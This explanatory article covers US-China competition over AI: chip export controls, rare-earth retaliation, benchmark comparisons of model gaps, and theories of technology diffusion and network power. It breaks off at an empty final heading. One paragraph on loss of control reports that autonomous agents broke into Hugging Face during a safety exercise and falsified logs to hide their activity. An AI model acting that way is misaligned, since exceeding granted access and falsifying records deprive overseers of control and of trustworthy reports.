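# Great-power competition over AI: does a technology war raise the risk of catastrophe or erode human autonomy?

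## What the technology war is and what it is feared to do

A great power is a state with enough military and economic strength to shape events far beyond its own region. Two great powers, the United States and China, are well ahead of the rest in artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2018, each government has used legal and economic measures to speed up its own country's technology and slow the other's. Officials and journalists often call this a technology war, though the term is figurative and the two countries have kept trading throughout. Some writers prefer "AI Cold War", a phrase from 2018 that critics dislike because it may help bring about the hostility it describes.

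AI is useful in almost every civilian and military activity, and the most capable systems may be hard to control. This leads to fears that the rivalry makes a catastrophe more likely and that, even without one, people will have less say over their own lives and the affairs they share.

### The instruments

Export controls are the main American instrument. They forbid firms to sell certain goods abroad without a government licence, and since October 2022 they have covered the advanced chips used to build AI and the machines that make those chips. The US Commerce Department also keeps a blacklist of companies, called the Entity List, and suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to any company on it. The US government also screens investment. It reviews Chinese purchases of American technology firms, and an executive order of August 2023 restricts American investment in Chinese chip,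 quantum and AI companies.

Governments also use subsidies to speed up their own technology, which is the other half of the definition. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $53 billion for the American semiconductor industry, and in 2024 the Chinese government opened a third state chip fund with 344 billion yuan, roughly $47 billion. Governments compete for skilled people too. The American rules of October 2022 stop US citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number of them stay there.

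China's strongest means of retaliation is minerals. In 2025 it produced an estimated 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey figures reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Makers of chips, satellites and weapons need these materials. Each side therefore holds a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain that others cannot bypass and that its holder can close to them. The American one depends on allies and partners, because the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, ASML, is Dutch and the largest contract chipmaker, TSMC, is Taiwanese.

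### From the 2017 plan to the Shenzhen summit

- July 2017: The Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- May 2019: The US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, on its Entity List. That year Washington also persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.
- October 2022: The United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later.
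- December 2024: China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for wider American chip controls.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower claimed cost. The chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.
- April 2025: After President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China put export controls on seven rare earth elements.
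- July 2025: Both governments issued AI plans within days of each other. The American one bore the title "Winning the Race"; the Chinese one proposed international cooperation on AI governance.
- October and November 2025: China widened its rare earth controls, then suspended many of its measures for a year after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea.
- May, September and November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and in September they agreed to open a channel on AI incidents.

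Friendly summits and technology measures run side by side, as the weeks around the last of these meetings show. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. At the summit on 19 November Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese summary of the talks left out the chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

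Five days later China extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports until 27 January 2027, a little past the end of the wider trade truce on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in an interview for Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing rules and its ban on sales to the American military remain.

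### The basic terms

A current AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers run the model through enormous numbers of examples and exercises and adjust the weights slightly each time to improve its answers. The processing power this takes is called compute, and engineers measure it in chips or calculations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and that DeepSeek-V3.1, released in the same month of 2025, took about 3.6 × 10²⁴, or one eighteenth as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

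Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the list changes quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. That group can be small, because the model fills about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's large data-centre processors, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private and sell access.

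Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The US government now also uses "super intelligence", in two words, to mean AI in general, as in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" it agreed to with China in September 2026.

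### Degrees of catastrophe

In this debate, a catastrophe means harm at least on the scale of a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, with millions of deaths or the breakdown of services on which millions depend. Societies have recovered from disasters near the lower end of that range. The collapse of organised life across most of the world would be worse, and recovery would be possible but uncertain. The most extreme outcomes are human extinction and the permanent loss of human control, which differ in kind because nobody would be able to repair the damage.

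Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. It can begin without any deaths. Small, reversible failures of control, which earlier writers had to imagine, have already happened. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA. People found and contained the agents, so the incident fell far short of a catastrophe.

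A lasting dictatorship that people ran with obedient AI would destroy human autonomy, even though it would involve no loss of control in this sense. Human autonomy is the ability of persons to direct their own lives and of peoples, and humanity as a whole, to direct their common affairs.

### Where the competition stands late in 2026

American models lead Chinese ones, probably by six to nine months. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single measure. In its data to December 2025, every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

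The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure using a different method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and fitted a formula in which the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. V4 Pro's fitted ability was level with that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

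The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months, but the gap depends heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% for GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, so its findings call for caution. But it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and Epoch's independent average is close to CAISI's figure.

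Smaller gaps reported in the news usually measure something else. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese lag at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The 3% is based on LiveBench, a benchmark on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. A percentage difference in scores does not convert into months, and models near the top of a test score close together even when harder tasks would separate them. Epoch AI also gives a lag of four months for 2026, but between open-weight and closed models from any country. Because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, headlines often present that figure as the gap between the US and China.

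The newest evidence suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. In late November 2026, the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article estimates the gap at nine months, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its mix of tests in ways that lowered Chinese scores. That summer, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had already placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

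All these comparisons are based on when models were publicly released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for some time before selling them. It also considers how large the lead would be if Chinese developers could not learn from American models. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, closes about half of that gap, but the evidence for this estimate is thin. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, and several of the companies deny that their progress depends on it.

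The gap in compute is also the clearest sign of unequal spending, and revenue is just as unequal. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But none of these figures shows whether the American lead is large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

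Other states matter mainly for what they supply or regulate. Europe has ASML and the first comprehensive AI law, but its models lag. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, below the 139.3 of the DeepSeek model released that January. Russia has no developer near the frontier, but it has a vast nuclear arsenal and uses AI on the battlefield in Ukraine. India contributes engineers and a very large market. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates offer capital and cheap energy for data centres, but they need American licences for the chips.

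### The claims in dispute

Those who fear the rivalry make five claims.

- It makes AI development less safe, because developers and governments that are afraid of falling behind spend less time on testing and alignment.
- It could lead to war, because a state that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker may decide to attack while it still can.
- It spreads misuse, as hurried releases, published weights and theft put the means of cyberattack or biological attack into more hands.
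- It concentrates power in the few companies and officials who control the strongest systems.
- It erodes human autonomy, because governments and firms justify surveillance, and the handing of decisions to machines, by the need to keep up.

The first opposing claim is that winning is safer, because if the United States slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government might be the first to build the most powerful systems. On this view, as Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks put it, "every month counts". The second claim is that policy can contain the rivalry through limits, rules and channels that let the two governments keep competing while preventing disasters neither wants.

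## AI as a general-purpose capability

Writers on AI often call it the new electricity. The phrase refers to an idea from economics, the general-purpose technology. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995), the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described these as technologies that most of the economy uses, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions in the fields that adopt them.

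- Pervasiveness: many industries use the technology as an input.
- Potential for improvement: it goes on getting better long after its invention.
- Innovational complementarities: when the technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive too.

Complementarity means that as a general-purpose technology improves, an industry that adopts it earns more from each improvement to its own technology. If z is the quality of the general-purpose technology, T the level of the industry's own technology, and π the industry's profit, then ∂²π/∂z∂T is positive. Better applications also enlarge the market for the general technology and make it worth improving. But neither side gains much until the other has improved its technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that firms which deal with each other only as buyers and sellers will innovate too little and too late.

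### Electricity, computers, nuclear weapons and AI

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe (2021) recount in *Engines of Power* that factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor and engineers could rearrange the factory floor. Electric motors supplied slightly less than 5% of installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. The full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about half a century after the first industrial dynamos.

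Computers followed a similar course. In the late 1940s a US Commerce Department survey estimated that about 100 large machines would meet the country's needs. Computers then spread through offices, factories and weapon systems, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The boom in productivity did not come until the 1990s.

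Nuclear weapons are not a general-purpose technology, although they changed world politics profoundly. Engineers improved them a great deal, but they have very few uses, and owning them does not make a country's factories more productive. A state can also keep a strong arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry.

AI clearly meets the test of improvement, and its uses already range from translation and programming to drug research and the choice of military targets. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cites a study of online job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. As a simpler check, Ding points out in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that advances in AI are changing electric vehicles, for instance by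 predicting when parts will need maintenance, but not the other way round. The evidence on complementarities is less complete. AI speeds up research in several fields, but economists still disagree about how far it has raised productivity across whole economies. Electricity and computers were also slow to raise it.

### Dual use, weapons and general intelligence

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies serve only a few purposes. An aircraft engine, for example, does little except propel aircraft, although aircraft improved for decades and changed how armed forces fought. Some scholars still count aircraft as general-purpose, and Ding and Dafoe accept that the boundary is fuzzy. They point out that analysts speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army, and in Chinese of its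 *zhinenghua* ("intelligentisation"), but have no such word for aircraft engines.

A weapon has a narrower range of uses than AI. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how armed forces adopt new technology, describes AI as an enabler, in contrast to a missile, a submarine or a tank. A drone that picks its own targets is a weapon, and AI is one of its components.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a single system can do, whereas "general-purpose" describes how widely an economy uses a technology and how much other people build on it. Electricity is a general-purpose technology with no intelligence, and thousands of narrow AI tools, each good at one job, could transform an economy without AGI. An AGI that its developer kept in the laboratory would change few industries directly.

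### Two theories of how technology shifts power

Scholars disagree about how a technological revolution makes one state stronger than another. According to leading-sector theory, a state rises when it monopolises innovation in a new, fast-growing industry and collects the profits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who has described the path to dominance as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

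Ding proposed a rival account in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024) and the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his diffusion theory, a general-purpose technology most benefits the state that spreads it through its whole economy, regardless of who invented it.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The gains come early, while the industry is new | The gains come decades after the invention |
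| Phase of advantage | Inventing first and keeping rivals out | Adopting widely |
| Breadth | A few fast-growing industries | Almost all industries |
| Institutions that help | Elite research and star scientists | Training for large numbers of ordinary engineers |

Ding tests them on three historical cases. He finds that mechanisation spread across many trades in Britain during the First Industrial Revolution because the country had many people who could work with machines. Mechanics' institutes taught these people at evening lectures.

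The second case runs from 1870 to 1914. Germany had outstanding chemists and a celebrated chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which American firms used to make interchangeable parts in almost every branch of industry.

Japan is the most useful case because leading-sector theory predicted a change of leadership that never happened. In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024). Ding compared the two countries' total factor productivity, or output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Japanese productivity grew as fast as American productivity in the industries that produced information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it intensively.

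Ding claims less for these cases than some of his readers do. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that the book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. It addresses the narrower question of how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did.

Three cases are few, so Ding also ran a statistical test on a larger group of countries. He compared their training in software engineering with how far they had adopted computers, and the results supported the first step of his argument, that skills help a technology spread. The second step, that this spread increases national power, still depends mainly on the three cases.

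### What electricity did to armed forces

*Engines of Power* extends the argument to war. Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to affect military power only after a long delay, through many applications and higher factory output. They also expect armed forces to benefit most in countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology, since civilian firms do most of the development and employ most of the skilled people.

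Their evidence is the electrification of warfare from the late nineteenth century to the Second World War. Many observers expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon, and one magazine in 1911 imagined electric waves that would destroy everything across hundreds of miles. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, made the opposite mistake in 1904 when he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electricity mattered through searchlights, telephones, the aiming of naval guns and the interception of enemy signals, and it also mattered in factories. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its manufacturers were building 30,000 a year.

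The delay was long even where the technology worked. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Radar depends on a discovery made in 1888 but played its pivotal role half a century later, in the Second World War.

Ding and Dafoe tested the claim about civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian armed forces trained scientists, paid for research and were the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat, in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and when the First World War cut off imports, its factories could not make the missing equipment. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted messages that revealed Russian marching orders, and took 100,000 prisoners.

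Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, which require a narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe take this as a sign that general backwardness was not the main cause of Russia's failure with electricity. The comparison is fairly good, but Russian submarines depended on German engines, and it covers only one pair of countries.

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Ding and Dafoe estimated that if AI followed the same timetable as electricity, its full military effect would come around the 2050s, counting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They acknowledged that technologies may now spread faster. The use of AI on the battlefield in Ukraine is consistent with their theory, which allows for scattered early applications.

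Horowitz puts more weight on the adopting organisation. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies operate them. He has suggested that if civilian firms continue to lead in AI, its military applications could spread quickly and narrow the gaps between the United States, China and others. He added that this might not happen if the most important uses are purely military or if many states cannot afford the compute.

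Ding and Dafoe reply that obtaining a technology is not the same as absorbing it. For example, a navy that bought one dynamo had not electrified its fleet. Open-weight models make this distinction more important. A state with the right processors can now download a model that trails the frontier by only months, which supports Horowitz's view on access. But the state must still retrain its staff and reorganise its logistics and intelligence, and Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe all expect states to differ in how well they do this.

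### Adoption in the United States and China

If Ding is right, America's six-to-nine-month lead in models matters less than how widely each country uses AI. Adoption is much harder to measure. A US Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of businesses were using AI at the end of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. We can't tell from these figures which country is ahead, because the American one covers firms and the Chinese one covers people.

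In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" plan, which sets explicit targets for spreading AI. It calls for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. That term could cover both a company with one chatbot account and one that has rebuilt its production line around AI, so officials could report meeting the targets even if productivity hardly changed.

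In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, published nine months before that plan, Ding found that China was better at inventing technology than at adopting it. More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020, fewer than one in ten of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States, and had less than half as many AI practitioners. Ding also blamed government policy, because rules on data storage and censorship made foreign cloud services hard to reach. Large state companies avoided the cloud over security concerns.

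Most of these figures predate ChatGPT and concern older digital technology, so they are reasonable evidence that Chinese firms have been slow adopters but weak evidence about their use of AI in 2026. Uptake was also slow in other countries. In an April 2024 survey that Ding cites, 7% of American respondents and 1% of Japanese respondents used ChatGPT every day.

Ding doubts that the Communist Party can direct the spread of AI from above. He told China Leadership Monitor that central planning can work for high-speed rail, but that the spread of a general-purpose technology to smaller businesses depends on the market. "AI Plus" will test that view, since it is also based on the belief that adoption matters but goes against his advice on how to bring it about.

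### Doubts about the diffusion theory

Drezner, whose summary of leading-sector theory Ding disputes, now agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he finds the new theory of little use to governments. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), he objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. If green technology turned out to have wider uses than AI, a government that had trained AI engineers would have prepared for the wrong technology. He also objects that the delay is long and few politicians plan decades ahead. The first objection is weaker for AI than for most new technologies, since AI already shows at least two of the three marks of a general-purpose technology, but the second still holds.

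Two other contributors, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask what makes a country's training system effective. Unless Ding can specify this beforehand, his argument risks being circular, with a system counted as good because the technology spread. Ding concedes that he has not specified it. He replies that the institutions have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but have always served to broaden the base of engineering knowledge. His theory is therefore better at explaining past revolutions than at predicting which country's schools and universities will suit AI.

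David Kang explains the Japanese case more simply. Japan had far fewer people than the United States and was never likely to match it, whereas China has four times the American population and needs only a quarter of American output per person to equal the American economy. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s Japan reached about 85% of American output per person and 71% of total American output, while China's economy is now about 65% the size of America's and much less efficient. Ding's figures show that Japan was a serious challenger, but they do not refute Kang's argument about population, because a very large state could match American resources even if it spread AI less thoroughly.

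Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers quickly. Earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, spread slowly partly because skilled people had to redesign workplaces around them. An AI system can do some of that work itself by writing the software that connects it to a company's records and teaching the staff to use it. Most firms can also use AI over computers and networks they already have. If skill is the main bottleneck, as Ding argues, AI could shorten the delay, and superintelligence might remove it.

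However, a lack of skill was never the only obstacle to adoption. The American officers who resisted radio were protecting their authority, and the Chinese state companies that avoided the cloud were worried about security. Better AI would not resolve either concern. AI will probably spread fastest in software and office work, where firms can change their methods cheaply, and more slowly where they must replace machinery or where managers stand to lose control. To the extent that AI speeds its own adoption, a lead in the best models becomes more valuable, and leading-sector theory regains some of its force.

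### What this means for the rivalry

When countries compete over a general-purpose technology, one can gain without the other losing. If Chinese hospitals use AI to diagnose illness earlier, Americans are no worse off, and they may benefit from the published research. Military power is different because it matters only in comparison with a rival's. Higher productivity can also pay for more weapons, so each government has some reason to worry even about the other's civilian success with AI.

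American and Soviet negotiators could base limits on numbers of missiles and launchers, but AI has no single weapon to count. The same chips and models can process invoices or select military targets, which makes limits on AI harder to verify.

For the same reason, restrictions aimed at a rival's armed forces also affect its civilians. The chips that the United States withholds from China could have served drug companies and schools as well as weapons designers. Ding criticises the chip controls as an attempt to monopolise innovation and wants Washington to concentrate on spreading AI through the American economy. Yet his own theory suggests how the controls could work. Companies need chips to run AI models as well as to train them, so a shortage could slow adoption across the Chinese economy. Most of the firms held back would be civilian, and Beijing would have good reason to treat the controls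 as an attack on its economic growth.

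## How power in the digital age differs from earlier periods

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. By that definition, chips, engineers and money are resources that become power only when they change what somebody else does. A state with modest resources can have considerable power if others depend on something it controls. The Netherlands, for example, has no leading AI developer, but it is home to ASML, whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips.

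Older measures of national strength mostly counted resources, such as steel output, soldiers and warships. Much recent writing on digital power focuses instead on who controls the networks that carry money, data and components.

### Weaponised interdependence

The best-known theory of this kind of power comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). In *Weaponised interdependence*, they argue that the most important networks become more lopsided as they grow. They were arguing against a hopeful view of globalisation, held by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye among others, that trade makes states depend on each other, which makes coercion costly for both sides, and that lopsided networks even out over time.

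A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. In the simplest model, the probability that a newcomer connects to node *i* is kᵢ / Σⱼkⱼ, where kᵢ is the number of ties node *i* already has and the sum covers all nodes. A bank with 50 ties is then ten times as likely to gain the next one as a bank with five. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, and central firms learn faster because they see more business. Eventually a few hubs handle most of the traffic. They are hard to displace because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once.

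Banks use a messaging service called SWIFT to tell each other about payments. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York competitor. By 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted cheaper and safer messages and created this hub by accident.

A government that controls a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The US Treasury used its access this way after the attacks of September 2001, when it obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. A government can also shut others out of the hub, as the European Union did in 2012 when, with American encouragement, it made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint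 effect.

A state can exploit a network hub on its territory only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub, and laws and agencies suited to the purpose. If several states share that authority, they have to agree. About 97% of internet traffic between continents runs through some 300 cables, and many of the largest online companies are American, so US agencies can collect a great deal of information. But Farrell and Newman found no American institution with the power to order other countries off the internet. European privacy law also limits the information US agencies can collect.

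The United States needed its allies' agreement less than Farrell and Newman's theory implied. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after Washington threatened it with sanctions, even though European governments objected. The evidence for the theory is also narrower than its fame suggests. Farrell and Newman tested it in detail only on financial messaging and the internet, and mentioned supply chains as a likely further case.

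Later writers have narrowed the idea of weaponized interdependence. Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) limits it to cases in which an actor gains bargaining advantage from its position in a network that the others cannot easily leave. Edward Fishman, a former sanctions official at the US State Department, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that leading a market gives a state little leverage unless it has a near monopoly. His examples are the dollar, which is involved in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia's share of more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China's dominance in refining rare earths.

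### The American hold on chips and chipmaking machines

ASML's most advanced machines print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 million to $300 million, and ASML makes only about 70 a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once dominated the business, never managed to build an EUV machine. Because ASML has spent decades working with specialised suppliers, such as the German mirror-maker Carl Zeiss, every maker of leading chips now has to use its machines.

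The hub, ASML, is in the Netherlands, so Washington has to rely on Dutch export rules. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. It repeated this in June 2026 after the US Commerce Secretary asked whether one had got through, as Verdict reported in *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims the right to license goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

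The American and Dutch governments agree much less about ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on these machines. If they didn't, Washington would enforce the restrictions alone. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China. Ending servicing would probably put more pressure on China than restricting sales, because two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, while output at Chinese factories would begin to suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers.

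Nvidia's chips are legally simpler to control because the company is American. Its position also owes much to a network effect, since programmers have spent years writing AI software for its chips and would have to rewrite some of it to change supplier. But a country targeted by a chokepoint can choose to do without the product. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to almost nothing by November 2025, partly because Beijing had told China's largest technology companies not to buy its chips. China accepted weaker hardware in return for less exposure to American decisions.

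### China's hold on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and industrial machinery. Their ores are fairly common, but separating the metals is difficult and polluting. The International Energy Agency, in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, estimates that in 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the strongest magnets, up from about 50% of magnets in 2005.

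China's April 2025 controls covered both rare earth metals and magnets, and some foreign carmakers cut or temporarily stopped production. The October 2025 rules went much further, and would have required foreign companies to ask Beijing's permission to export many goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, even when neither buyer nor seller was in China. These rules were clearly modeled on the American foreign direct product rule. If applied in full, they could put about $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk, according to IEA figures reported by Enlit.

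Trump threatened China with a 100% tariff and a ban on sales of critical software. Three weeks later, under the Busan truce, China paused its October rare-earth export rules. In return, the United States reportedly delayed its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, as the law firm Clark Hill explains in *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). In Dahl's terms, each government got the other to hold back a measure that the other had wanted.

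In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), Farrell and Newman describe the United States as finding out what it is like to have its own methods used against it. Farrell told the New York Times that China had learned to "take a leaf from the U.S. playbook".

China has learned to collect information in the same way. In July 2026 it put 14 European firms on its export-control list, including Sindlhauser Materials, a small Bavarian coatings company that supplies ASML and relies almost entirely on Chinese minerals. Officials believe that Beijing picked Sindlhauser after studying Western supply chains for a year and a half, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*. China got the information from its licence forms, where it asks foreign customers for their buyers, the uses of the material and photographs of the product, as the Ukrainian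 business site Delo.ua reported in *EU ready to lift sanctions to rescue ASML supplier*. The German government had no comparable information about its own industry.

On 26 November 2026 the EU took a Chinese textile company off its Russia sanctions list, and Beijing said it was considering requests to release European firms, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. A month earlier, press reports had described such a swap, in which China would release Sindlhauser. The chokepoint that the United States controls in chipmaking therefore depends on supplies that China can restrict.

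Rare earths fit the 2019 theory only partly. China's share comes from scale, long investment and tolerance of pollution, and a magnet doesn't become more useful when other people buy one. The April controls were an older kind of pressure, which any seller can apply when its customers have no substitute. Only the October rule and the licence forms look like control of a network.

Using a chokepoint also gives others a reason to develop alternatives. According to the IEA, gallium and some heavy rare earths cost around five times as much in Europe as in China in 2026. This price gap makes mines and refineries outside China more attractive to investors, but they will take years to build, and Beijing could lower prices again before they open.

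### Private companies and the technopolar thesis

Ian Bremmer, who founded the political consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar". He meant that the largest technology companies have become powers alongside states because they set the rules in digital space, where governments have limited control. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so a private citizen decided whether a military operation could go ahead. Private companies also own the frontier AI models of the United States and China, whereas the US government owned the atomic bomb from the start.

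The history of the internet counts against the stronger versions of the thesis. Farrell and Newman recount that the Clinton administration chose to let online companies regulate themselves, and threatened a leading engineer with criminal penalties when he tried to place the internet's address system under an international body. A 1996 law freed websites from most liability for what their users posted, and companies such as Facebook and YouTube grew very large under its protection. The government therefore gave these companies much of their independence, and could take it back. China's government used this kind of power in 2020, when it halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale days before it was due.

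Farrell and Newman's later essay, *The Brewing Transatlantic Tech War* (2025), is subtitled "How Silicon Valley Got Entangled in Geopolitics—and Lost". Geopolitics also constrains Nvidia and ASML, which need government permission for some of their most valuable sales.

Bremmer is right that companies can decide for themselves where governments have not yet made rules, and that a government with no substitute for Starlink or a frontier model has to bargain. Companies also influence the rules, for instance by telling politicians that regulation would mean losing the race with China. But no company has the police or courts that a determined government can use to compel obedience.

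### Copying, counting and speed

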